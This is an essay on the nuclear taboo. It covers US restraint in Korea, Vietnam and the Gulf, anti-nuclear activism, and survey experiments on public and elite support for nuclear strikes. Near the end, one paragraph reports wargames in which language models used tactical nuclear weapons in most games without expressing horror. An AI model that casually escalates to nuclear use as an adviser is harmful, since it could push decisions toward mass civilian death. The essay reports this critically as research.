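Truman was thinking about both morality and escalation when he decided against using nuclear weapons in Korea. Dean Rusk, then a State Department official, recalled that Truman refused to attack a dam on the Yalu River after the air force reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy it. Truman later said that he could not bring himself to order "the slaughter of 25,000,000" or a third world war. But he had not ruled out nuclear use entirely. In April 1951 the American commander in Korea received authority for an atomic strike if China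 launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

Eisenhower had more bombs available, since the American stockpile had grown from 250 in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953. In March 1953 he admitted that Korea offered few good targets, but he thought that nuclear weapons would be worth using if they brought a substantial victory. He hesitated because of the allies, who expected their countries to be the battleground in an atomic war with the Soviet Union. In May the Council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China if the truce talks failed. Under the plan, American forces would drive Chinese soldiers out of their trenches with mustard gas and then hit them with atomic weapons. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later. No one knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Tannenwald credits the taboo only with preventing casual use of nuclear weapons, which left time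 for a settlement.

### Vietnam: the fullest record of motive

The United States had many nuclear weapons during the Vietnam War, and North Vietnam had ports, bridges, railways and airfields that they could have targeted. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use them. Officials still worried that a nuclear attack would bring China into the war, though the Joint Chiefs thought this less likely than civilian officials did.

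Some civilian officials also thought nuclear use was wrong. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1964 that he could not imagine a case in which he would consider it. In 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last, which he marked "virtually unthinkable", was to turn part of North Vietnam into a wasteland with small nuclear weapons. Early in 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged American marines at Khe Sanh, Gen. William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington soon shut it down for fear of a leak.

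McNamara insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons, and that their use had been militarily undesirable and morally unacceptable. Tannenwald finds his claim about world opinion implausible, and the files support her. In 1965 Undersecretary of State George Ball warned Johnson that using nuclear weapons against China would expose the United States to the charge that it used them only on non-whites, and would put almost irresistible pressure on the Soviet Union to intervene.

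Richard Nixon had few moral objections to nuclear use. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger and a few aides drew up Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that possibly included nuclear strikes on mountain passes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests against the war that October. His memoirs say he had earlier rejected using nuclear weapons because the uproar would have damaged his foreign policy. If so, other people's belief in the taboo restrained him. However, accounts from this period are unreliable. Nixon said in 1985 that he had considered nuclear use four times as president, including once to end the Vietnam War, but Kissinger publicly denied it.

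### The Gulf: little need for a bomb

Before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush privately decided not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. When the defence secretary asked about nuclear options, Gen. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." White House chief of staff John Sununu reportedly said "we just don't do things like that". In public, the administration was deliberately vague so that Saddam Hussein would fear a nuclear response. The private remarks are therefore better evidence than usual, because American leaders had a reason to sound more willing to use the weapons than they were.

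However, the United States did not need nuclear weapons to beat Iraq. Tannenwald replies that it had good alternatives partly because the stigma had pushed it to develop them. That may be true, but the Kennedy administration had also wanted stronger conventional forces so that it would not have to choose between nuclear war and giving way. The taboo also drew attention away from other kinds of destruction, such as the bombing of Iraq's power and water systems, which led indirectly to many civilian deaths.

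### Testing the rival explanations

Wars against opponents that could not retaliate are the best test of whether fear of retaliation explains non-use. Iraq is a clearer case than North Korea or North Vietnam, which also had no nuclear weapons but were backed by the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and by October 1953 the CIA's director believed it could launch an atomic attack on the United States at any time. China had no bomb during the Korean War but tested one in 1964, before most of the American fighting in Vietnam. Fear of retaliation also influenced Washington through its allies. Churchill's worries about British cities show that some of the "world opinion" Dulles complained about was fear of being bombed.

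A shortage of bombs and a lack of targets help explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea in 1950, but not why it held back in Vietnam or the Gulf War. Fear of a wider war helps explain restraint in Korea and Vietnam, but much less in the Gulf War, where the obvious alternative explanation is that nuclear weapons were not needed militarily. No single material explanation covers all three wars, which is a good reason to think that the norm mattered. But each war had at least one practical reason for restraint, so none of them isolates the norm's effect.

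The economist Thomas Schelling explained the line between nuclear and conventional weapons as a focal point, a solution that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Two enemies trying to limit a war can easily tell whether anyone has used a nuclear weapon, but they would find it much harder to agree on how small a permitted nuclear weapon must be. This explains why the limit is zero. Tannenwald objects that the line stood out only because people had made it stand out, for example through the UN's definition.

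In 1965, Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, gave a briefing at the State Department on hypothetical devices for Vietnam that used a nuclear explosion to propel conventional weapons. One would have had only conventional effects on its target, and in another version the explosion would have taken place in the United States. His audience still unanimously opposed them, which shows how firm the line against nuclear use had become. Their reaction fits a taboo, but it also fits Schelling's account, since even a harmless exception would have blurred the line.

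According to Tannenwald, the historian John Lewis Gaddis argued that moral considerations helped keep the United States from using the bomb in the early Cold War. He called this self-deterrence, meaning that leaders held back without an enemy forcing them to. Self-deterrence describes Truman well. Paul's tradition of non-use better describes Eisenhower and Nixon, who cared about the damage to their country's standing but did not share the moral objection. McNamara and Rusk come closest to having internalized the taboo. Each explanation can be right about different people, and the norm could restrain a president who did not believe in it as long as enough other people did.

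The American files contain much less about why other countries held back. The historian Avner Cohen argues that Israeli leaders were reluctant to consider nuclear use in the wars of 1967 and 1973 partly because of the global norm and partly because of their own moral code. The Soviet Union built up its conventional forces in the late 1960s so that it would not have to start a nuclear exchange in a war with NATO, which looks more like prudence than adherence to a norm.

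## Did anti-nuclear activism help to create the norm?

Public pressure is one of Tannenwald's four pathways to the nuclear taboo, but it is not the same as activism, because people can recoil from a weapon without joining a march. There is little evidence that the anti-nuclear movement started the norm against nuclear use, and rather more that it strengthened the norm and stopped governments from reversing it.

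### Three waves of protest

The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the anti-nuclear movement, counts three great upsurges of protest in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (2013). The first came in the mid to late 1940s and brought together atomic scientists, pacifists, supporters of world government and Japanese survivors of the bombings. It faded as the Cold War intensified. Tannenwald describes the wider public as mostly quiet about the bomb until the early 1950s. In October 1949 citizens of Hiroshima broke the rules of the American occupation to hold the first rally that openly demanded the abolition of the bomb.

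The Stockholm petition of 1950 was far larger, but communists organised it and it served Soviet policy, so it is poor evidence of independent activism. Many people with no interest in helping Moscow also supported it, and nobody can now separate the two kinds of support.

The second wave of anti-nuclear activism began after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific in March 1954. The bomb, code-named Bravo, was about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the crew died, and radiation certainly played a part, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents. Women in Japan started a petition against the bomb that 32 million people eventually signed, according to the editor's introduction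 to Wittner's *The Power of Protest* (2004).

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. By July 1953, scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Fallout therefore gave even people who never thought about strategy a reason to care about nuclear weapons. In the United States, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) campaigned from 1957 for an end to testing. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in 1958, and its Aldermaston marches drew as many as 150,000 people. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain. Other protesters trespassed on weapons sites or sailed into the testing zones.

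The third wave rose in the late 1970s and peaked under President Reagan, whose officials talked loosely about fighting a nuclear war. American campaigners united behind the Nuclear Freeze, a proposal by the defence analyst Randall Forsberg for both superpowers to stop testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. Nearly a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982. That autumn the Freeze won a majority in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Meanwhile, Europeans protested against new missiles on both sides of the Iron Curtain, and Wittner reports an estimate that five million people demonstrated in the autumn of 1983.

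### What activists added to public fear

Tannenwald credits the movement with spreading information, making a moral argument and mobilizing opinion. The information was mostly about fallout. Scientists and peace groups taught people to see nuclear weapons as close to a poison as well as very large explosives. This was awkward for John Foster Dulles, who was trying to persuade the public that small nuclear weapons were ordinary munitions. In April 1957 the physician Albert Schweitzer made a widely heard radio appeal against testing, warning that more radioactivity would be a catastrophe for the human race.

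The moral argument was most prominent in Britain, where CND's leaders saw making it as their main task. One of them, Canon John Collins, told a meeting of 5,000 people in February 1958 that nuclear arms were perhaps "the supreme moral issue of our day". Activists also insisted that governments had to justify their nuclear policies to everyone those policies endangered, including foreigners. In a New York Times advertisement in November 1957, SANE asked readers to put loyalty to "the human community" above their own country's interests.

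American officials noticed the change in opinion. A national intelligence estimate of June 1955 reported growing public pressure on governments to disarm, and especially to make sure that nobody would use nuclear weapons in war. Western governments kept peace groups under surveillance, tried to derail Pugwash meetings, and spread propaganda that they sometimes knew to be false. They also hid information about radiation. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90 in food. (A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.)

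The secrecy about radiation is good evidence that officials feared what activists might tell the public. The surveillance is weaker evidence, since governments also watch groups that have no influence.

In August 1958, Eisenhower remarked that the new hydrogen bombs were less powerful than world opinion. He was answering advisers who had brought him enthusiastic reports of recent weapons tests and wanted more of them. The remark shows that opinion was limiting what he could do about testing. It is much weaker evidence that opinion would have stopped him from using a bomb in a war. Most of the archival evidence on protest has the same limitation.

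### The testing moratorium and the test ban

Two months after the Bravo test, Eisenhower told the National Security Council that a pause in testing might put the Soviet Union in an awkward position. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he complained. But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing, and he was reluctant to overrule them.

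In March 1958 American intelligence expected the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to announce a halt to Soviet tests within days. Dulles proposed that Eisenhower announce a two-year American suspension, to begin after the coming series of tests. According to *299. Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Dulles argued that a Soviet halt would put the United States in an awkward position and that good world opinion was vital to its cause in the long run. Khrushchev made his announcement at the end of the month, before the Americans had agreed on anything.

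Dulles returned to the subject that August. John McCone, the Atomic Energy Commission's new chairman, had suggested continuing underground tests without limit and capping the fallout from the rest. Dulles answered that this was no longer enough. According to the Office of the Historian's *166. Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that without a radical step the United States would have to "go it alone" as a militaristic nation. He said that Japan, India and the governments likely to come to power in Britain and West Germany could not stand with it. He thought isolation was a greater danger than a massive atomic attack, as long as the United States could still retaliate. Donald Quarles of the Defense Department accepted Dulles's political judgment but replied that the country would lose militarily by stopping tests.

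This meeting is some of the best evidence that protest mattered. Dulles spoke about which foreign governments would remain friendly, and in the democracies on his list, that depended partly on voters. A march in Britain could therefore affect American policy even if no American official cared about the marchers.

But Dulles also wanted monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union, which he hoped would begin to open it up. That August, an international conference of scientists reported that a network of 170 control posts could detect most tests. Eisenhower announced the American offer the day after the conference ended. The three nuclear powers rushed to complete last-minute tests in September and October, then stopped.

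The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union, the participant whose citizens had the least power to object, resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Khrushchev ended the moratorium under pressure from his military and during a crisis over Berlin. President Kennedy resumed underground testing within weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. In November 1961 he told the National Security Council he doubted that domestic politics would ever allow the United States to test in Nevada again.

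An activist then helped get negotiations moving. In November 1962 Kennedy asked Norman Cousins, the co-chairman of SANE, to convince Khrushchev that he sincerely wanted a test ban. Cousins went back and forth between the two leaders, persuaded Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech, and wrote part of it. Khrushchev was delighted with the speech, which Kennedy gave at American University in June 1963. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space.

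Several of Kennedy's officials credited the public with the test ban treaty. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, named SANE, the group Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling as the main forces that pushed the president towards it. McGeorge Bundy wrote that it "was achieved primarily by world opinion". These statements deserve some weight because officials usually prefer to take the credit themselves, but only Wiesner credited activists in particular.

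The governments also had strategic reasons for a treaty. Kennedy feared a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons, and he especially wanted to stop or isolate China, which was preparing its first test. The Soviet Union worried about a West German bomb and was quarrelling with China. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides. Burr and Montford's documents show these motives alongside concern for public opinion, but we can't tell from them which mattered more.

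The treaty's terms fit both explanations. It ended the tests that produced most of the fallout, which was the public's main complaint, but let the weapons laboratories keep the underground tests they needed. A government would want these terms if it were trying to quiet protest while giving up as little as possible. But underground tests were also the hardest to verify, and Khrushchev would not accept enough inspections for a complete ban, so a government that cared only about verification might have ended up with the same treaty.

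### How far protest changed policy

Wittner credits the movement with the most influence. He argues that public opinion, driven by activists, was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons. He supports this with many statements in which officials admit to being under pressure. Eisenhower, for example, said in 1958 that testing was "not evil" but that "people have been brought to believe that it is".

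The statements are real, but Wittner exaggerates how much leaders' views had to change. He writes that Eisenhower took office with no interest whatsoever in arms control. But Burr and Montford describe Eisenhower as personally interested in halting tests, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf thinks he was open to arms control but preferred his own proposals. If Eisenhower was already willing, activists needed to do less to persuade him.

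Two specialists raised a related objection when Wittner presented his work, according to the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*. David Patterson, a historian who had edited the State Department's published documents, considered the movement only one of several important influences on mostly pragmatic leaders. Stan Riveles, a retired arms negotiator, said he and his colleagues had responded to the movement every day but had also worked to change public opinion. His example was Reagan's "zero option", an offer to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. The administration expected Moscow to refuse and made the offer to win public support for deploying the missiles.

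Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and met often with disarmament activists, accepted the zero option, contrary to what Reagan's officials had planned. They found they could not withdraw an offer they had made so publicly. "We had to take yes for an answer," said Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency. The resulting 1987 treaty removed all intermediate-range nuclear missiles from Europe. Activists had not designed the treaty, but without the protests Reagan might never have made the offer.

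Knopf's findings are more modest than Wittner's and easier to defend. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) tested statistically whether protest helps explain when American governments sought strategic arms talks during the Cold War, and found that it was a significant source of those decisions. This does not fully establish that protest caused them, because a new missile or a crisis could lead people to protest and also make a president want to negotiate.

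In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) concludes from his case studies that protest helps to decide what governments negotiate about. Eisenhower would have preferred to discuss other ideas, but protest at home and abroad put a test ban at the top of the agenda. The Freeze never became policy, though it made Reagan begin talks with the Soviet Union earlier than he had intended. Activists had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began, but they could help a president win the Senate's approval at the end.

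Knopf, who took part in the Freeze movement himself, also suggests that protest can have a less direct effect by forcing leaders to spend time learning what nuclear weapons do. There is some evidence that the Freeze brought out an anti-nuclear streak in Reagan, who began saying in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". This is closer to the taboo than an arms treaty is, but Knopf presents the general idea as speculation.

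### Did activism start, strengthen or protect the norm?

The timing suggests that activists did not start the norm. Truman halted the atomic bombing of Japan on 10 August 1945, before there was any significant anti-nuclear movement. Dulles complained about a taboo in 1953, a year before the Bravo test and several years before SANE and CND existed. Of the large campaigns, only the Stockholm petition came early enough, and it owed much to Soviet support. The atomic scientists of the 1940s may have had some influence, since they were among the first to compare the bomb with poison gas. But Truman's own reaction, the UN's definition of weapons of mass destruction and the horror of Hiroshima explain the norm's origins at least as well.

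Activism more plausibly strengthened the norm than created it, though organised protest and general revulsion are hard to separate here. In the mid-1950s, American polls began to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first, and they still did when Tannenwald wrote in 2005. This change came after the first hydrogen bomb tests but before SANE and CND were founded, so those groups were partly a product of the opinion they went on to spread. Their clearest contributions were publicising information about fallout that governments were trying to hide and pressing for a test ban. No government had accepted a ban on testing a weapon before, so the treaty helped to mark nuclear weapons as different from all others.

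Critics can reply that arsenals kept growing while protest was at its height. In a 2010 interview, Tannenwald agreed that the movement failed by its own standard, because there was almost no disarmament until the end of the Cold War. She thinks its most important achievement was to make it impossible to treat the bomb as just another weapon. The growth of arsenals is strong evidence that activists failed to create a norm against possession, but a government can build thousands of warheads and still dread using one. A more serious problem for Tannenwald is that NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first against a Soviet invasion throughout the protests of the late 1950s and the 1980s. Even if activists strengthened the norm, they did not get it into military strategy.

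The strongest evidence for the influence of activism is that it helped to keep the norm from being reversed. Eisenhower and Dulles spent years trying to make small nuclear weapons respectable, and blamed public opinion when they failed. Organised groups were only part of that opinion, and their role is much clearer in the dispute over the neutron bomb in 1977 and 1978. This was a small nuclear weapon that produced less blast and heat than others but more radiation. By the traditional rules of just war it was arguably better than the huge warheads the United States already had. Opponents feared that it would make nuclear weapons seem more usable and blur the line between nuclear and conventional war, which could have weakened the norm. A revived anti-nuclear movement turned the public against the weapon, and President Carter shelved it.

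This evidence comes mainly from democracies. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, argues that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. That is probably right, and the Soviet return to testing in 1961 fits it. But Evangelista concludes in *Unarmed Forces* that activists and scientists who worked across borders sometimes made a crucial difference to Soviet policy by bringing information and ideas into a closed society. They did this by reaching insiders, since there was no free public to mobilize.

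### When protest gains attention, and what happens when it fades

A few people are always campaigning against nuclear weapons, but most of the time hardly anyone notices. The sociologist David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that public concern does not follow the size of the danger. He gives the example of a couple of dozen people who marched to a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in August 2023. They got little attention and no visible response from the government, even though a major film about Robert Oppenheimer was in cinemas.

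Meyer finds that protest grows mostly when experts disagree and some of them feel shut out. Factions inside government have little reason to involve the public as long as they expect a hearing, but a side that is losing badly looks for allies outside. The trigger may be a new weapon, a newly recognised danger such as fallout, or a change of policy such as Reagan's retreat from arms talks. Organisers still have to be ready to use the opportunity, but the political situation explains the growth of protest better than clever tactics do.

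Protest declines once governments seem to be dealing with the problem, even if they have not solved it. Concessions make further protest seem less urgent and split moderates from those who want more. After the 1963 treaty, many activists thought the worst was over, and others turned to the Vietnam War. The number of nuclear tests went up because the superpowers moved their testing underground, where it attracted much less notice. Meyer describes a paradox of arms control in which agreements that protest helped bring about also protected the arms race from further protest.

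Meyer still counts such results as wins. Movements nearly always demand much more than they get, and sometimes they succeed by preventing something worse. For example, Congress eventually paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles originally proposed. He also warns that causes are hard to establish when effects may take years to appear. The Freeze looked like a failure in the mid-1980s, when military spending was rising and new missiles were arriving in Europe. A few years later, the Cold War was over and the superpowers were cutting their arsenals.

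Those delays make it hard to test Wittner's view that governments show restraint when protest is strong and become reckless when it is weak. He says the movement declined sharply in the 1990s, and he links the decline to the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, the US Senate's rejection of a comprehensive test ban, and the second Bush administration's plans for new nuclear weapons. But in the same decade the United States and Russia made deep cuts in their arsenals, and governments signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996.

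The level of protest has affected the norm against use much less than it has affected testing and weapons programmes. Most of the American war in Vietnam fell between the second and third waves of protest, when few people were campaigning about nuclear weapons. Bundy nevertheless recalled that no president who used the bomb there could have hoped for "understanding and support from his own countrymen". By then the expectation of non-use no longer depended on an active anti-nuclear movement.

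## Would the norm hold if breaking it promised a military gain?

In Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf, American leaders had both practical and moral reasons to avoid nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from those cases about what they would do if a nuclear weapon were clearly the best tool available. Over the past fifteen years, political scientists have tried to find out with survey experiments. They give each participant an invented news story about a crisis, vary some detail at random, and compare the answers. If people who read that a nuclear strike would work much better are much more willing to choose one, their aversion to nuclear weapons has limits that don't show up in ordinary polls.

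### What the public would accept

Daryl Press and his colleagues began their research expecting to find a strong aversion to nuclear strikes. Press explained in Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms* that they wanted to know how large an incentive people would need before they reluctantly accepted one. Their American participants read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. When both strikes were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success and the conventional one had 45 percent, about half preferred the nuclear one.

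A taboo should not give way like this. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) pointed out that people who hold a true taboo should not easily change their minds about what is wrong when the costs and benefits change. But about half of the participants still chose a conventional strike that was more likely to fail than succeed, even with a terrorist nuclear bomb at stake. Many Americans apparently dislike nuclear weapons enough to accept a serious military disadvantage.

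Americans have become uneasy about Truman's decision to bomb Japan in 1945. In a modern poll described in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, only 28.5 percent supported dropping both bombs, and 31.6 percent favoured a demonstration of the bomb. The best-known experiment on the nuclear taboo moves Truman's choice to the present day. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) asked about a war that Iran had started and that had already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president could invade, which would probably kill another 20,000 American troops, or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city. In one version, a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians. In another, a conventional attack would kill the same number, and in a third, a nuclear strike would kill two million.

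More than half of the participants preferred a nuclear strike to the invasion, and about 60 percent approved of one even if it killed two million civilians. A majority supported the strike even though both the nuclear taboo and the rule against deliberately killing civilians should have counted against it. But the story asked people to weigh foreign civilians against their own country's soldiers, which would strain almost any norm.

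Americans are not alone in their willingness to use nuclear weapons for a military gain. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino later ran an experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In its scenario, as described in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025), terrorists in Libya were preparing a chemical attack on the participant's own capital that would kill about 3,000 people. A nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of stopping them and a conventional strike 45 percent, and either would kill 2,700 people. The French were as willing as the Americans to use nuclear weapons, the Israelis were more willing, and the British were less willing. Schwartz (2024) found that Americans would also be surprisingly supportive of nuclear strikes by allies and partners.

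None of the enemies in these stories could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Support for a nuclear strike is low when the enemy can. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found little support among Americans, Japanese or South Koreans for a nuclear strike on North Korea, even in retaliation. Lauren Sukin found little American or South Korean support for using nuclear weapons first against North Korea or Russia. This is what we would expect from deterrence. It means the taboo is weakest against enemies that cannot retaliate, which is where it is needed most.

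### How much depends on the question

Ordinary polls give very different results. In January 2025, Battistelli and Farruggia asked 802 people in Italy, an umbrella state, to choose between two statements. Eighty-one percent agreed that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and that using them is always wrong. Only 10 percent agreed that they are merely more powerful and that using them may sometimes be appropriate, and the rest did not answer. Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland point out that ordinary polls in France, Britain and the United States also find fairly strong opposition to nuclear use, contrary to what the four-country experiment suggests.

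Battistelli and Farruggia think both kinds of survey are accurate but measure different things. Ordinary polls record what people believe when they consider the matter calmly and in the abstract, while experiments are designed to capture how people react when they feel threatened. Critics say the experiments push participants towards supporting nuclear use. In the four-country study, for example, the headline of the American news story reported the military chiefs' view that a nuclear strike would double the chance of success. Sagan and Valentino reply that their stories are realistic. They add that participants feel far less fear and anger than Americans felt in 1945, so the experiments may understate how many people would support nuclear use in a real war.

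That is a good answer about emotion but a weaker one about the headline claim, because in a real crisis people would hear from the strike's opponents as well as from generals.

The Italians' reasons help explain how the same person could call nuclear use "always wrong" and later approve of it. Among the 81 percent, 51 percent objected mainly to the harm to civilians, 15 percent feared retaliation, 8 percent worried about the environment and 8 percent about setting a precedent. Only 18 percent, or about 15 percent of the whole sample, said that nuclear use was immoral in itself or illegal. The others gave reasons that depend on the consequences. If a government convinced them that a particular strike would kill few civilians and provoke no retaliation, many would lose their main objection.

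Several researchers have tested whether other information moves people the opposite way. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) reran a key question from the Iran experiment, about saturation bombing a city, with variations. They concluded that a majority of Americans would probably oppose such an attack in real life. According to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches, people were much less likely to approve of the strike if the researchers had first asked them to think about law and ethics, even if they did not know the law or disagreed with the norm. Because the question was about saturation bombing, the study is better evidence for the norm protecting civilians than for the nuclear taboo.

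In a more direct test of the taboo, Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells gave some participants a vivid description of the aftermath of a nuclear blast. Those participants were less likely to prefer or approve of a nuclear strike. A casualty figure in a news story conveys little of what a blast does to people, so some of the support for nuclear strikes in earlier experiments may have come from participants who had not imagined the effects.

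*Breaking Bad* makes the more serious accusation that survey experiments prime Americans for war crimes. Goddard and Larkin also worry that people may come to believe a nuclear attack on civilians is an acceptable option. They suggest that researchers should at least tell participants afterwards how much destruction the weapons would cause and what international law requires.

In a real debate, somebody would also dispute the legal argument or the description of the blast, so Sagan and Valentino's 2025 experiment, *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, paired messages for and against nuclear use. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account by Sagan's research centre at Stanford, CISAC, reports that most messages had limited effects, which the replies largely cancelled. Legal and moral arguments had little effect. A warning that American use would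 encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies lowered support much more, and still lowered it after people had read the counter-argument.

This suggests that the effects Carpenter, Montgomery, Koch and Wells found might shrink in a public argument, though not necessarily vanish. It also supports Paul's idea of a tradition over Tannenwald's idea of a taboo, because the argument that lasted was a prudent one about precedent. Fear of setting a precedent also seemed to be the main objection among the Americans Press and colleagues surveyed, but only 8 percent of the Italian opponents gave it as their reason.

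### Would leaders listen to the public?

The people who might decide whether to launch nuclear weapons seem more reluctant to use them than ordinary citizens are. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied American wargames held between 1958 and 1972, in which members of the political and military elite played out crises. Players worried about retaliation and about being seen as warmongers. Other research has also found a strong aversion to nuclear use among elites, even when a nuclear strike would have had major military advantages.

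Voters' wishes might still influence leaders. Researchers tested this in late 2024 and early 2025 on 420 American and 406 British government employees in policy roles, and on 103 members of the British parliament. Each participant played the national security adviser. In one scenario, the president or prime minister had publicly threatened a nuclear response if Iran used chemical weapons. Iran then used them, killing at least 4,700 of the participant's own troops and 6,100 local civilians. Nuclear missiles had a high chance of destroying Iran's remaining chemical weapons but would cause significant harm to others nearby. Conventional missiles would do less harm but had only a moderate chance of success. Some participants read that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81 percent opposed it.

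Among the American employees, 34 percent said they would probably advise a nuclear strike if the public opposed it, and 57 percent if the public supported it. Public support raised the share from 26 to 42 percent among British employees and from 19 to 35 percent among parliamentarians, though with so few parliamentarians the last result fell just short of statistical significance. It also raised the share of American employees who thought the president would probably choose a nuclear response, from 48 to 67 percent.

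Public opinion had less effect once an enemy had used nuclear weapons. In a second scenario, North Korea attacked an American or British naval group and the South Korean port of Busan with nuclear missiles. Public support raised the share who would advise nuclear retaliation by only 9 to 11 percentage points, and the effect was statistically clear in one of the three groups. This fits the idea that the taboo is about first use.

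In a third scenario, Pakistan used nuclear weapons against Indian troops, and India had to decide whether to retaliate. All three groups thought retaliation more likely if the Indian public supported it. Among the American employees, the share who expected retaliation rose from 61 to 82 percent. So a public that accepts nuclear use can make its government's threats more believable abroad, even if the government ignores the polls.

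These results make it harder to dismiss surveys of ordinary people. They also fit the history of Eisenhower and Nixon, who both worried about public reaction to nuclear use more than they shared the public's objections. But most of the participants were government employees recruited through an online survey platform, and few of them would take part in a president's decision. The scenario also described a leader who had already promised a nuclear response and would lose face by backing down. The most worrying result may be that 34 percent of the American employees would probably advise a nuclear strike even if most of the public opposed it.

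For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran crisis games in which language models led two fictional nuclear-armed powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models mostly discussed this as a practical matter and never expressed horror. They reached full-scale nuclear war only three times, two of them because of random accidents built into the game. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne offers two explanations: the models may lack the fear that restrains people, or the human taboo may also be fragile and never have faced enough pressure to break. The results don't show which is right. The models had no voters to answer to or cities to lose, and the game declared a winner. In an earlier crisis game, language models were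 also significantly more aggressive than human national security experts. Payne's results are a reason not to assume that an AI adviser would share the human norm, but they are poor evidence of how strong that norm is among humans.

### What more precise weapons would change

Most of the experiments offer people a nuclear strike that works better than a conventional one. Governments are now building nuclear weapons that might have such an advantage in practice while killing fewer bystanders. The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, has an explosive yield of 300 kilotons, and about half of the missiles would land within 120 to 200 metres of the target. Operators can set the yield of the new B61-12 bomb as low as 0.3 kilotons, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb's, and its guidance may bring half of the bombs within five metres of the target. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated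 that an American attack on China's missile silos with Minuteman missiles would kill three to four million people, while an attack with precise weapons might kill as few as 700.

The lower figure assumes that the bombs explode in the air, which limits fallout. Goddard and Larkin, who cite the calculation, warn that no nuclear weapon is inherently discriminate. Even a small one would cause great destruction in a city, and fire and radiation are hard to predict anywhere. They use these weapons to show that different reasons for nuclear restraint, which surveys often treat as the same, lead to opposite predictions.

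If leaders hold back because they fear the damage they would suffer in return, precise weapons make nuclear use more likely, since a leader may hope that a small strike will bring a small reply or none. James Cartwright, a retired general who once commanded American nuclear forces, raised the question of whether precision made the weapons more usable in a 2017 interview and answered, "It could be."

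The prediction is the same if leaders hold back to protect civilians. The norm of civilian immunity forbids armed forces to target civilians deliberately and requires any accidental harm to them to be in proportion to the military aim. A 300-kiloton warhead can hardly meet that standard near a town, but a very small, accurate one might meet it in a remote area, so the norm would no longer rule out every nuclear strike. Some scholars accept that risk. They want the United States to choose its targets in line with the laws of war, and to reduce the temptation to use nuclear weapons by promising never to use them first.

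The argument from credibility predicts the opposite. If an enemy doubts that the United States would destroy whole cities over a limited attack, it may try one. The enemy is more likely to believe that the United States would make a limited reply, and so less likely to attack. This has been the main argument in Washington for the new weapons. In 2018 the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, said that the United States needed to be able to respond in kind. But weapons accurate enough to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces could tempt their owner to strike first, and the enemy might then fire early for fear of losing those forces.

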